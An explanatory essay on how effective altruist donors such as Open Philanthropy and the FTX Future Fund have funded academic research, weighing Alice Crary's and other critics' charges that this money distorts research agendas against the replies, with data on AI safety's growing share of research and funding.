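# Effective altruist funding and academic research agendas: the critics' case and the replies

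## Effective altruist money in universities and the 2023 book

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement whose followers direct money and careers to whatever they estimate will do the most good. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded it around 2010, influenced by the utilitarian Peter Singer. Early on, followers favoured cheap measures against poverty and disease, such as mosquito nets for regions with malaria, along with campaigns for farmed animals. Some followers "earn to give", which, as Democracy's *The Long Long Long Run* explains, means taking a high-paid job in finance or technology to donate much of the salary.

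Longtermism, which grew out of this movement, is the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority or, in its strong form, the top one. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection from Oxford University Press, opens with the milder version. The reasoning is that people not yet born count as much as people alive now, that there could be trillions of them, and that present choices affect whether and how they will live. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. If so many lives depend on such a risk, even a small reduction in it is worth a great deal. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI that escapes human control. A permanent worldwide despotism would also qualify, although humanity would survive it.

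Donors who care about the far future often pay people to study the threat of hostile AI, because they cannot buy protection against it the way they can buy mosquito nets. Some of these researchers work in universities.

### The funders and the institutes

The most important funder here is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent of GiveWell in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said the couple had given over $4 billion through the organisation. Other donors gave more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025, and the staff want these donors' share to grow.

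Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes by three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Tractability is how much philanthropic money can add to progress. Neglectedness is how few resources a problem already receives, which the staff treat as a reason to expect more from each extra dollar. AI safety, or work on the danger that advanced AI escapes human control, did well by these criteria, and Coefficient Giving takes credit for getting the field going from 2015. By October 2022 the organisation had spent $260 million on risks from advanced AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more*.

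Two institutes at Oxford received repeated grants. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, studied global catastrophic risks. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) employed philosophers and economists to work out how people and institutions can do the most good. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to GPI, totaling about $17.6 million, and eight to FHI, totaling about $20.4 million.

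| Institute | Date of award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPI | February 2018 | $3,112,969 | Three early-career research fellows, over five years |
| GPI | 2020 | $3,298,715 | More early-career fellows in philosophy or economics |
| GPI | 2021 | $3,333,997 | General support |
| GPI | 2022 | $2,296,001 | General support |
| GPI | 2023 | $2,506,291 | General support |
| GPI | October 2023 | $3,078,461 | General support |
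| FHI | 2016 | $115,652 | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness |
| FHI | 2017 | $1,995,425 | General support, including work on the governance of AI |
| FHI | July 2018 | $12,250,810 | Risks from AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy" |
| FHI | After July 2018 | $939,263 | New doctoral positions |
| FHI | After July 2018 | $1,586,224 | Research Scholars Programme |
| FHI | 2021 | $3,121,861 | Research Scholars Programme, over two years |
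| FHI | No date given | $30,000 | Survey of economists on catastrophic risk |
| FHI | No date given | $400,000 | Administration and operations |

The July 2018 award was by far the largest. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* lists it as up to £13,428,434 over three years, with part of the money conditional on successful hiring. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) reported that it was the largest gift Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had received.

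Most of this money paid for people's time, mostly early in their careers. Open Philanthropy specified that GPI's first grant was for three fellows without tenure. FHI's later grants went largely to doctoral students and junior scholars. "General support" means that the funder did not tie the money to a project, so the scholars could pick their own questions within the institute's mission. The donor had already made its choice by backing an institute with that mission. Still, a fellow on a fixed-term contract has more reason than a tenured professor to care what the next grant will be for.

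Open Philanthropy said it set the amount for the doctoral positions by pooling the judgments of a committee that had reviewed the proposal. Coefficient Giving now describes a similar approach to catastrophic risk. It says the goals are so hard to measure that a formal cost-effectiveness estimate for a single grant is of little use to staff, who rely mainly on qualitative comparison. These grants were not based on a count of results, although critics often accuse EA of funding only what it can count.

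Jaan Tallinn, one of the first engineers at Skype, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. MIT Technology Review also lists him as a donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, an early centre of research on the long-term effects of AI.

The Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin is harder to classify. Part of its money came from Elon Musk, whose foundation gave the university $10 million for it in 2021, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's Foundation Made One Of Its Biggest Ever Donations* (2023), which relays a Bloomberg report. Musk is not an EA funder in the way that Tuna and Moskovitz are, and MacAskill has publicly worried about people confusing Musk's outlook with his own. But the initiative has close intellectual ties to EA. Population Wellbeing Initiative's *People* lists the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who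 works on tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes, and the economist Kevin Kuruc, the managing director. Both are also affiliated with GPI. Many of their colleagues study fertility, public health and inequality with no visible link to longtermism.

Musk has called population collapse potentially the greatest threat to the future of civilisation. The College Fix's *Research from the funded group supports Musk's concerns over declining fertility* highlights one of the initiative's papers, "With a Whimper: Depopulation and Longtermism", co-written by the initiative's director, Dean Spears. The paper's subject clearly matches Musk's concern, but that does not settle whether his gift shaped the researchers' interest or was attracted by it.

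Donors can also fund scholars outside such institutes. They can pay for a fellowship or a doctorate, offer a prize for essays on a set question, or pay a department to cover a scholar's teaching, which frees a term or a year for research without creating a new post.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was a second big funder for most of 2022. The foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched it that February to support projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. Bankman-Fried had met MacAskill as a student. According to a Vox account quoted in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy*, he wanted to work on animal welfare, but MacAskill persuaded him that he could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away. MacAskill was on the fund's team, as was Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the 2018 grants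 to both Oxford institutes for Open Philanthropy. Scholars who wanted longtermist money in those years were therefore dealing with a small circle of people.

The fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. In *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, Howcroft (2023) found from archived copies of the fund's website that it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments by June. At least 20 researchers at leading universities, including Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge, received grants of more than $100,000 each. University-linked projects received over $13 million, roughly a tenth of the June total. One recipient at Brown studied long-term economic growth, and another at Cornell worked on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The fund also offered prizes of up to $1.5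 million for critical perspectives on AI, so at least some of its money was available to people who disagreed with it.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team resigned the same day and warned grantees that it would probably be unable to honour its commitments.

Korbinian Kettnaker had started a doctorate at Cambridge in the philosophy of computer science that October, relying on a $158,000 grant from the fund. The money was to cover fees of about £27,000 a year and a stipend of £18,000, but none of it had arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find another source, and he found none. He asked the university to hold his place for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February.

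People who had already received their grants might have to return the money. Under US bankruptcy law, creditors may be able to recover payments that a company made in the 90 days before it filed, and a separate kind of claim can reach back two years. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, told Howcroft that about a dozen people with grants of between $100,000 and $2 million had contacted him. None of the grantees he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait. One American student was trying to return more than $150,000. Universities had also received FTX money. *Stanford University will return 'entirety' of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million* (Pollard and Randles, 2023) reported that Stanford had announced in September 2023 that it would return all its gifts from FTX and related entities.

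The fund lasted nine months, and in that time some scholars came to depend on it for their fees and rent. That is good evidence that they were vulnerable to the loss of a single donor, but the collapse doesn't show whether the money had changed what anyone studied.

### The critics' book

The collapse gave EA's critics a larger audience. Gruen wrote in *The predictably grievous harms of Effective Altruism* that a series of financial hustles in cryptocurrency had started to expose the movement's dangers. Her disagreement with EA predated the scandal and was initially about animals.

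At an animal rights conference in 2020, activists and academics compared their experiences of EA, and both groups had stories of it harming animal protection work, according to the editors' account in EcoLit Books' *Book Review*. Those conversations led to *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does: Critical Essays on Effective Altruism*, which Oxford University Press published in early 2023. Its editors are Carol J. Adams, a feminist writer and activist, and two philosophers, Alice Crary of the New School in New York and Lori Gruen of Wesleyan University. In the book, Gruen and Crary (2023) summarise the editors' charge that EA's answers support some of the social structures that cause suffering.

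The book has a foreword by the Oxford political theorist Amia Srinivasan, an introduction, seventeen chapters and a coda. One of the three reviewers in Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism* lists activists, lawyers, philosophers, farmers, theologians and biologists among the contributors. Much of the book is testimony. Brenda Sanders, who runs vegan programmes in Black communities, argues that only someone who knows how activism works there can judge whether hers is effective. Kathy Stevens writes about the animal sanctuary she founded. Other contributors take on cage-free egg campaigns, cultured meat and Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-aligned group that tells donors which animal charities to support. Michele Simon's chapter is an example of the book's empirical argument at its best. She argues that sales of meat substitutes are easy to count, but a shopper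 who buys one may be replacing another plant food and eating as much meat as before.

A recurring complaint in these chapters is that funders prefer large organisations with countable results, and that local groups, sanctuaries and activists of colour lose out. Reviewers with very different politics have pointed out that this complaint comes from people with a stake in the funding. Gary Francione, a law professor who wants to abolish all use of animals and is himself critical of EA, wrote in Oxford Public Philosophy that most of the essays "are just complaints about not getting funding." *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a hostile post on the EA movement's own forum, objects that the harms fall mainly on activists who now compete less well for grants, and that no contributor seriously weighs those losses against the gains to others. People who were turned down have an interest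 in the matter, but they also know better than most what the funder asked of them. Their evidence therefore deserves some weight on how EA donors choose, and less on whether the choices were wrong.

Nearly every chapter concerns animal advocacy in some way. In a chapter-by-chapter review for teachers, also titled *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, the philosopher Daniel Weltman classes eleven of the seventeen chapters as animal ethics. The other six range more widely, but one has "Animal Advocacy" in its title, and Crary's uses Animal Charity Evaluators as an example. A short coda discusses longtermism "in very broad terms", as Weltman puts it. John Sanbonmatsu's chapter on capitalism discusses it in detail, and Matthew Halteman's chapter mentions it.

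The book contains little about universities. Srinivasan remarks in the foreword that EA, unlike the great social movements of the past, came out of the activism of Oxford philosophers. In the introduction, the editors place EA in a top-down tradition of approaching social problems, one that does not treat listening to the people in social movements as a basic rule of method. Both are comments on philosophy, and Crary develops the point in her chapter, arguing that EA's detached way of reasoning is itself at fault. Adams writes about the "rational economic man" she finds behind EA and about sexual harassment in the movement, and Gruen writes about reform and revolution. In Weltman's summary, none of the seventeen chapters is about the funding of academic research. Anyone who uses the book to argue that EA grants skew what scholars study is extending a case about animal charities and needs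 evidence about universities from elsewhere.

Halteman's chapter comes closest to the topic. He objects to the millions that EA donors spend on highly educated, affluent people who work on AI, but in his subtitle he invites the same donors to make higher education a priority in their giving for animals.

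## How the critics say funding distorts a field

Crary had made her case in print two years before the book came out. Crary (2021), in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, an article for the journal Radical Philosophy, traced EA's faults to its picture of morality and argued that its money carries those faults into the fields it enters. She writes mostly about animal advocacy, but the argument is general. She doesn't number its steps. In order, they are roughly these:

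1. Some values are visible only to people who approach a situation with the right sympathies and experience.
2. EA judges from a detached standpoint, so it cannot properly assess efforts to change society.
3. EA funders therefore favour work whose effects their measures can detect.
4. Organisations that need the money adapt their missions to those measures, or keep their objections to themselves.
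5. The field narrows.

The critics' claims about funders and recipients could be checked, and they might be true even if the philosophical claims about values and detachment are wrong. For example, a funder may favour countable results simply because they are easier to defend to donors.

### Why Crary thinks EA cannot judge social change

Crary builds on what she calls the institutional critique, which comes mainly from economists and political theorists. They object that EA looks at single actions and their immediate effects, and so overlooks coordinated efforts to change the institutions that cause suffering. Measurability bias means favouring work whose results are easy to count, such as handing out mosquito nets, over work whose results are not, such as a revolution, which nobody can test in a controlled trial. These critics think the bias does political harm because it hides the political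 roots of misery and weakens the movements that might remove them.

According to Crary, some of EA's defenders concede that some EA programmes have relied too heavily on numbers. These defenders are the philosopher Brian Berkey and, writing together, Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer. They deny that EA's principles are at fault, because those principles call for evaluating anything that has consequences, including strikes and boycotts. Sebo and Singer want effective altruists to use history and social, political and economic theory to judge what such tactics achieve. If they are right, a funder who ignores social movements is practising EA badly and could learn to practise it better.

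Crary thinks this reply is valid up to a point, and she answers it with a philosophical critique of consequentialism, the view that actions are right if they bring about the best consequences. She especially objects to the idea that moral reasoning should take "the point of view of the universe". She contrasts this with the work of a group of women who did philosophy at Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. They allowed for the view that values are objective but accessible only to people with a suitable sensibility. To see that a joke is humiliating, for example, a listener needs some feeling for what it is like to be its target.

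Crary also denies that "the most good" exists. Foot held that benevolence is one aim within morality, and Crary adds that it can conflict with others, such as giving people what they are owed. When justice rightly takes priority, Crary says, it is a mistake to call the result morally worse because people are less happy. If so, a funder who ranks charities by total good is ranking them by a quantity that does not exist.

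Her composite critique combines the two. She argues that actions and institutions cannot be described accurately without value judgments, so an assessor who approaches them with complete detachment cannot judge an attempt to remake them, even with better data. The philosopher Dan Boscov-Ellen found this convincing in *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, his favourable review of the book in Oxford Public Philosophy, though he noted that a few contributors still hope EA will broaden its idea of effective action.

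The argument has a gap, though, because even if judging a movement takes engaged understanding, a foundation can hire people who have it or let them choose the grants. Crary could answer that the foundation would still put their judgments into a single ranking of what does the most good. But her own worry about reforming factory farms is largely about effects. She accepts that reforms can ease many animals' pain and might even hasten the end of the industry, but she fears they might prolong it instead. The history and political theory that Sebo and Singer recommend could help with that disagreement about what will happen. Weltman found the same uncertainty in several of the book's animal chapters. Sanders, for instance, does not make clear whether she rejects EA's test of effectiveness or thinks her own outreach would pass it.

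### The 2019 ratings

Crary's main example is the list of charities that Animal Charity Evaluators recommended for 2019. The evaluator gave nine groups one of its two highest ratings, and at least eight of them worked on farmed animals. The possible exception, Faunalytics, does research for other advocates. Crary says six of the eight mainly seek better treatment for animals within industrial farming. She considers the other two closer to structural change: the Good Food Institute, which promotes meat substitutes and cultured meat, and Sociedade Vegetariana Brasileira, which promotes plant-based diets in Brazil.

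The argument for focusing on farmed animals rests on scale and neglectedness and has little to do with measurement. Crary reports that, according to the evaluator's website, people kill 3,400 farm animals for every dog or cat put down in a shelter, yet groups that help farm animals get a small fraction of donations. The preference for welfare reform fits her case better, because the evaluator also said on its website that it was more confident in assessments of such reforms' short-term impact than in assessments of long-term systemic change.

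The evaluator's own documents only partly fit this criticism. In a comparison chart, Animal Charity Evaluators (2019) gave the Good Food Institute a top rating despite low confidence in the score for its programmes' impact, and noted that the institute had yet to achieve some of the outcomes it most hoped for. The chart also lists a weakness close to Crary's own objection: Compassion in World Farming USA, one of her six, sought only welfare improvements, with uncertain long-term effects, and made no case against using animals for food. When it announced the ratings, Animal Charity Evaluators (2019) recommended another of her six, the Federation of Indian Animal Protection Organisations, for its work to get companies to offer more vegan products and its training of activists.

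The research director told a reader that the staff had no formula for combining the scores. They talked until they agreed, and if they could not, the two directors decided. Crary's argument does fit one change that year, when the Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court to win legal personhood for apes, elephants and other animals, lost the recommendation it had held since 2015. The announcement does not explain why.

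The evaluator clearly leaned towards welfare reform but was also willing to back a long shot. Neither fact shows how its ratings affected the field. Crary calls such evaluators king-makers that partly defund the groups they rate badly and push others to change their missions, but she names no group whose income fell or whose mission changed. The pressure is plausible, given the sums. Animal Charity Evaluators (2020) estimated that it had influenced over $26 million in donations since 2014, and The Humane League, a top-rated group, had expansion plans that would cost between $1.1 million and $4.6 million. But Crary also says EA brought substantial new funding to animal advocacy. If most of the $26 million was new, local groups could have kept every dollar they had while their share of the total shrank. To find out, someone would have to compare the groups' accounts before and after EA donors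 arrived and estimate what would have happened without them.

Crary claims that advocates mute their objections for fear of alienating funders. This claim is even harder to test, because the people with the most to lose are the least likely to speak up. The book's contributors did speak up, but some had little EA funding to lose. An anonymous survey of grantees would be better evidence.

Even if the field did narrow, defenders can reply that it should drop what works badly. One post on the EA Forum, *measurability is doubly important in animal advocacy*, argues that measurement matters more when the beneficiaries cannot represent themselves. Hens, unlike people, cannot complain about a charity that fails them. This is a good reason to measure something, though Simon's point about sales of meat substitutes shows that a charity can easily measure the wrong thing.

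The philosopher Richard Chappell, who wrote the hostile review on the same forum, argues that the book is exactly what one would expect if EA were doing everything right. Even donors who choose well disappoint the people they turn down, so he wants the losses weighed against the gains. He praised one chapter for giving evidence that a strategy EA donors favour can backfire. According to the chapter, cage-free campaigns in India steer shoppers away from traditional eggs from free-roaming hens and towards factory-farmed eggs only slightly better than the standard ones.

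Chappell also misread one contributor, Halteman. He quoted Halteman as asserting that it is wrong to spend tens of millions on technological long shots while neglecting injustice today, but Halteman had introduced the thought with "One might object". Halteman pointed this out in the comments, and Chappell apologised and deleted the passage. Chappell's main objection doesn't depend on that passage, but it has less force against Crary, who denies that gains and losses add up to a single total.

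### Four ways that money could shape scholarship

Crary says little about universities. She argues that detached ideas of reason have organised research in philosophy for more than half a century, partly for ideological reasons, but that began long before EA had money to give. Applying her argument to research grants extends it, and the charge of measurability bias does not apply well, because Open Philanthropy did not choose its Oxford grants by counting results. The idea that a big funder's preferences become the field's might still apply. A donor could select scholars who already do the work it likes, redirect others towards that work, discourage criticism, or lend its favourites prestige.

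Funding can distort a field through selection, without pressure on any researcher. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, illustrate this with drugs against irregular heartbeats, which many doctors around 1980 believed would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and tested whether patients on the drugs survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others tested whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker kind of study. Morganroth did not change his views, but researchers like him now published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government panels, and their method became standard. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the death rate. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

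Some readers may suspect that the money biased these researchers unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner simulated a community in which that could not happen. Twenty scientists choose between treatment A, which works 50% of the time, and treatment B, which works 45% of the time. In each round they test whichever they think is better, share results with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Their methods differ, so B looks better in some hands than in others. A company that sells B funds any scientist whose methods inflate B's apparent success rate by more than a set amount. In one set of runs this was three percentage points, so the company paid anyone for whom B seemed to work more than 48% of the time.

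The money lets a scientist run more trials, which also brings more influence over newcomers. When someone leaves the community, the replacement copies the methods of scientist *k* with probability

*E*ₖ / Σ*E*ₙ

where *E*ₖ is the number of trials that *k* runs per round and the sum covers everyone who remains. If 19 scientists remain and each runs 75 trials, each has about a 5% chance of passing on their methods. If the company pays for 100 more trials by one of them, that scientist's chance rises to about 11%. Over many rounds this adds up. Even modest funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better treatment, although every scientist reasoned honestly and took no notice of who was paying.

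Research questions can spread in the same way. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that scientists already differ in the questions they ask, often for reasons of their own, so a funder only has to choose among them. The people it picks then publish more and train more students. A donor who funds philosophers already interested in the far future, and their doctoral students, could change what the next generation studies without changing anyone's mind. A scholar may therefore truthfully say that a grant did not change their views, even if it shifted the field. Similarly, whether Musk's gift shaped Spears's interest in depopulation or followed it matters much less for judging the balance of research than for judging Spears.

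The analogy is limited because the company in the model profits when scientists are wrong, while a donor who wants to prevent human extinction has good reason to want accurate estimates of the risks. But donors who are already convinced that a danger is grave may be more impressed by scholars who agree with them, and so end up selecting for that conclusion anyway.

Redirecting scholars is expensive, at least in medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which sometimes sets money aside for research on topics of its choosing. Myers scored how closely each proposed project resembled the scientist's earlier papers, and found that scientists would need about a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar. For a virologist who had just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys, this small shift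 is roughly the step from testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys to testing one for simian immunodeficiency virus. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) concludes that scientists are costly to move once their careers have begun.

EA grants are therefore unlikely to have turned many established scholars into longtermists. But philosophers who change topics don't have to replace laboratory equipment, which often costs over $100,000 apiece. Most of the EA money at Oxford also went to people early in their careers, who had less past work to abandon. A doctoral grant can influence a student's choice of topic before that choice becomes hard to reverse.

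There is much less evidence that EA money discourages academic criticism. In the case of the heart drugs, companies cancelled the contracts of Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, after he identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing the drugs more rigorously. His colleagues noticed without anyone having to threaten them. A junior scholar with an EA grant may have similar reasons for caution, but that does not show that scholars have kept quiet, and the FTX Future Fund did offer prizes to critics.

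Prestige can prolong the effect of selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes a loop in which funding leads to publications and promotion, and promotion gives the funded researchers' views more weight. Other funders can unintentionally add to the bias. When Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that backed the most productive scientists, the bias increased because some of those scientists owed their productivity to the company. The community did much better when the agency ignored trials that the company had paid for. A hiring committee that counts papers might make the same mistake by favoring a philosopher whose fellowship left more time to write.

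### What counts as distortion

Here, distortion means a change in a research agenda that is caused by funding and makes the agenda worse by some stated standard. The standard is obvious for the heart drugs, since the trial showed that they were killing people, but no trial will show how many philosophers should work on the far future.

One possible baseline for judging distortion is what scholars would have studied without the donor, though they would then have had other funders with their own priorities. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) notes that philosophers of science largely regard value-free science as an unrealistic ideal. It also cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that academics with industry funding published more and could take up more novel topics. Public funders have preferences too. Members of Congress ask the NIH for research on particular diseases,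 and the director of its mental health institute said that some of its targeted grants were meant to open up relatively neglected fields. EA funders say much the same about their grants. If steering scholars towards a neglected topic is enough to count as distortion, then the NIH also distorts research.

Holman and Bruner's results give only limited support to people who worry about narrowing and might prefer to judge a field by its variety. The more the simulated scientists' methods varied, the less often they settled on the better treatment, even without company money, and the variety also gave the company a range of methods to select from.

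Crary would presumably ask whether research serves the people and animals it concerns, in the judgment of someone engaged with their lives. That standard depends on her account of values, the most disputed part of her argument. A less demanding test is whether a topic has grown faster than the arguments and evidence for it justify. Critics and defenders could both accept that test, though they would still disagree about how good the arguments are.

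Halteman's appeal to EA donors to fund higher education is in tension with the wish for less EA money in universities, because he recommends methods that a critic of donor influence would fear, for a cause he believes in. In the comments under Chappell's review, he sketched how such funding might work: a donor pays for a campus centre with a large gift, and its directors use small grants to nudge other academics towards work on changing the food system. Elsewhere on the forum he cited agribusiness as a precedent, which he said had used America's land-grant universities, public institutions with a long tradition of agricultural research, to make its view of animals seem scientific and normal. He added that universities short of cash will often accept restrictions that suit the donor.

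## Longtermism, AI risk and the reply from neglectedness

Crary also attacks longtermism, and here much of the money she objects to does pay for research. She argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that longtermist donors fund work on misaligned AI and engineered pathogens, and that their money spreads an obsession with extinction at the expense of people suffering now.

Crary's main example is climate change. Longtermists put existential risks first, so a disaster that killed billions but was not existential would rank lower. Ord has written that thirteen degrees of warming would be a calamity on an unprecedented scale, but not an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive fifteen degrees. Both rank AI and engineered pathogens above climate change. Crary answers that climate change is already killing and uprooting people, and that racialised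 and Indigenous groups bear far more than their share of the harm.

She also thinks the ranking fails by its own standards. Ord considers environmental damage more likely to cause extinction indirectly than directly, by destabilising politics and worsening other dangers, and she sees no reason why an indirect cause should matter less. A longtermist could agree and add the indirect risk to the total, and the two sides would then be disagreeing about how large the risk is.

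Crary separately criticizes abstract work in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different people or different numbers of people. The field asks, among other things, whether an extra happy person makes the world better. Some philosophers think the number of people makes no moral difference in itself. Longtermists think an extra happy life is a gain, which is why the trillions of people who might one day live count for so much in their calculations. Crary takes neither side. She thinks the question is empty when philosophers ask it in the abstract, because a detached method hides the just and unjust relationships that help determine what is right.

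Whether this claim is true does not depend on whether donors have funded population ethics or drawn too many philosophers into it. Singer accepts the utilitarian method that Crary rejects, but he doubts that humanity has reached a uniquely important moment and wants EA to concentrate on present suffering. He argues that helping people out of poverty is about as likely as anything else to improve the future, and is worth doing regardless.

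Crary offers little evidence about the money itself. She notes that the 2022 grants of the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, generally match the priorities in Ord's and MacAskill's books. This shows that donors funded what they said mattered, but not what the recipients would have studied otherwise.

### Philosophers and the AI companies

Crary (2026) makes a more specific accusation in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk given in Delft in April 2026. She traces longtermism to the transhumanists of the 1990s, who hoped to use technology to overcome disease, ageing and the limits of human intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI, joined one of their email lists, and in her account he made their ideas respectable among academic philosophers. Technology billionaires then funded institutes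 that lent those ideas more credibility.

Crary says the result is a moral excuse for AI companies. Their leaders want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level intelligence in all or most domains. If AGI is the route to a vast and happy future, the harms of building it, such as bias, lost privacy and exploited labour, look small. The field of AI ethics studies these harms. She says that people who campaign for AI safety often try to block regulation of anything else.

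How well Crary's charge fits depends on the donor. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants or jobs in the field, puts the OpenAI Foundation's expected giving to AI safety in 2026 at $250 million. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has an obvious interest in which dangers people study. But Tallinn's priorities for his Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, which a donor trying to excuse AI companies would be unlikely to fund. Coefficient Giving by default donates its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it funds. Crary mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who wants the US to halt AI research, but she treats him as the extreme case. Her charge is stronger against philosophers who want companies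 to build AGI carefully than against those who want them to stop.

### How donors helped to build a field

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, began studying the AI safety community with four colleagues at Princeton in 2022. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines the community's online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a campus group, read Bostrom, take a job at an AI company and then follow the forums for research to use at work. The paper describes how the community sustains itself but does not estimate how much smaller it would be without its donors.

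In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said these ideas would not have reached the public so fast without hundreds of millions of philanthropic dollars. But she does not think the community is distorting institutions. She said it has set up its own think tanks and polling organisations and uses them as other interest groups always have. She is more troubled by how fragile the older institutions were. She also found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, which fits the possibility that donors change a field by selection without corrupting anyone.

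There is some direct evidence that donors redirected people too. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, from the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey by the funder Coefficient Giving of several hundred people in the field. Over 60% named a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. The survey reached only people who had ended up in AI safety, and it relied on their own explanations. A funder has good reason to want such a result, but critics can use it too. The survey doesn't show whether these people would otherwise have worked on AI ethics or on ordinary software.

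Many AI safety researchers work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. Counting only university grants would therefore miss much of what donors have done.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres instead criticize the goal of building AGI at all. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the values behind this goal descend from Anglo-American eugenics. The acronym covers seven movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the history of these movements and read what their members wrote. In a summary with the same title, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres object to building a system whose uses nobody has defined.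 They want researchers to build systems with a clear scope instead.

A research question's origins are weak evidence about whether it is worth asking now. Eugenicists developed much of modern statistics, and epidemiologists still have good reasons to use it. Gebru and Torres also write about the drive to build AGI, so their history bears only indirectly on grants to people trying to keep AGI under control.

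### AI safety's share of research and funding

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), a post on the EA Forum, gives the most detailed recent count. It used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), though the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS.

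The researchers then searched the full texts for ties to a list of safety organisations and funders. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a tie, as did 150 of the 954 papers they could retrieve from 2026, about 16%. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgments of 120 papers over the whole period, at least ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder. These are minimum figures, and the researchers think they missed about a tenth of the affiliations.

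Most of the recent growth therefore seems to come from people whom EA donors do not pay. That weakens the idea that the field depends on their money, but early grants could still have shaped what newcomers study, as company money did in Holman and Bruner's model. The success of chatbots could also explain the growth, since it gave researchers everywhere a reason to take an interest in the field.

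The field looked much smaller by a broader measure. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which draws on hundreds of millions of articles, concluded in *Still a drop in the bucket* that AI safety was growing fast but remained a tiny part of AI research. Its data stopped at the end of 2023, before the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024.

The money has grown quickly too. Manifund's estimates for AI safety are as follows:

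| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
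| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders together | About $17 million | $53 million |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the total expected for 2026. Both shares are rough because many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses, some dollars appear twice when funders give to each other, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The money is also more concentrated than it looks from the list of names, because Moskovitz, who backs Coefficient Giving, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026.

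The table leaves out government budgets and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. One public scheme, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, has over £27 million from backers that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Companies also have a large presence in safety research. At the three conferences, 107 safety papers had at least one author from Google DeepMind, and 74 had at least one from OpenAI. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an EA Forum post that raises concerns about concentrated funding, names the Hewlett and MacArthur foundations among the newer funders from outside the movement.

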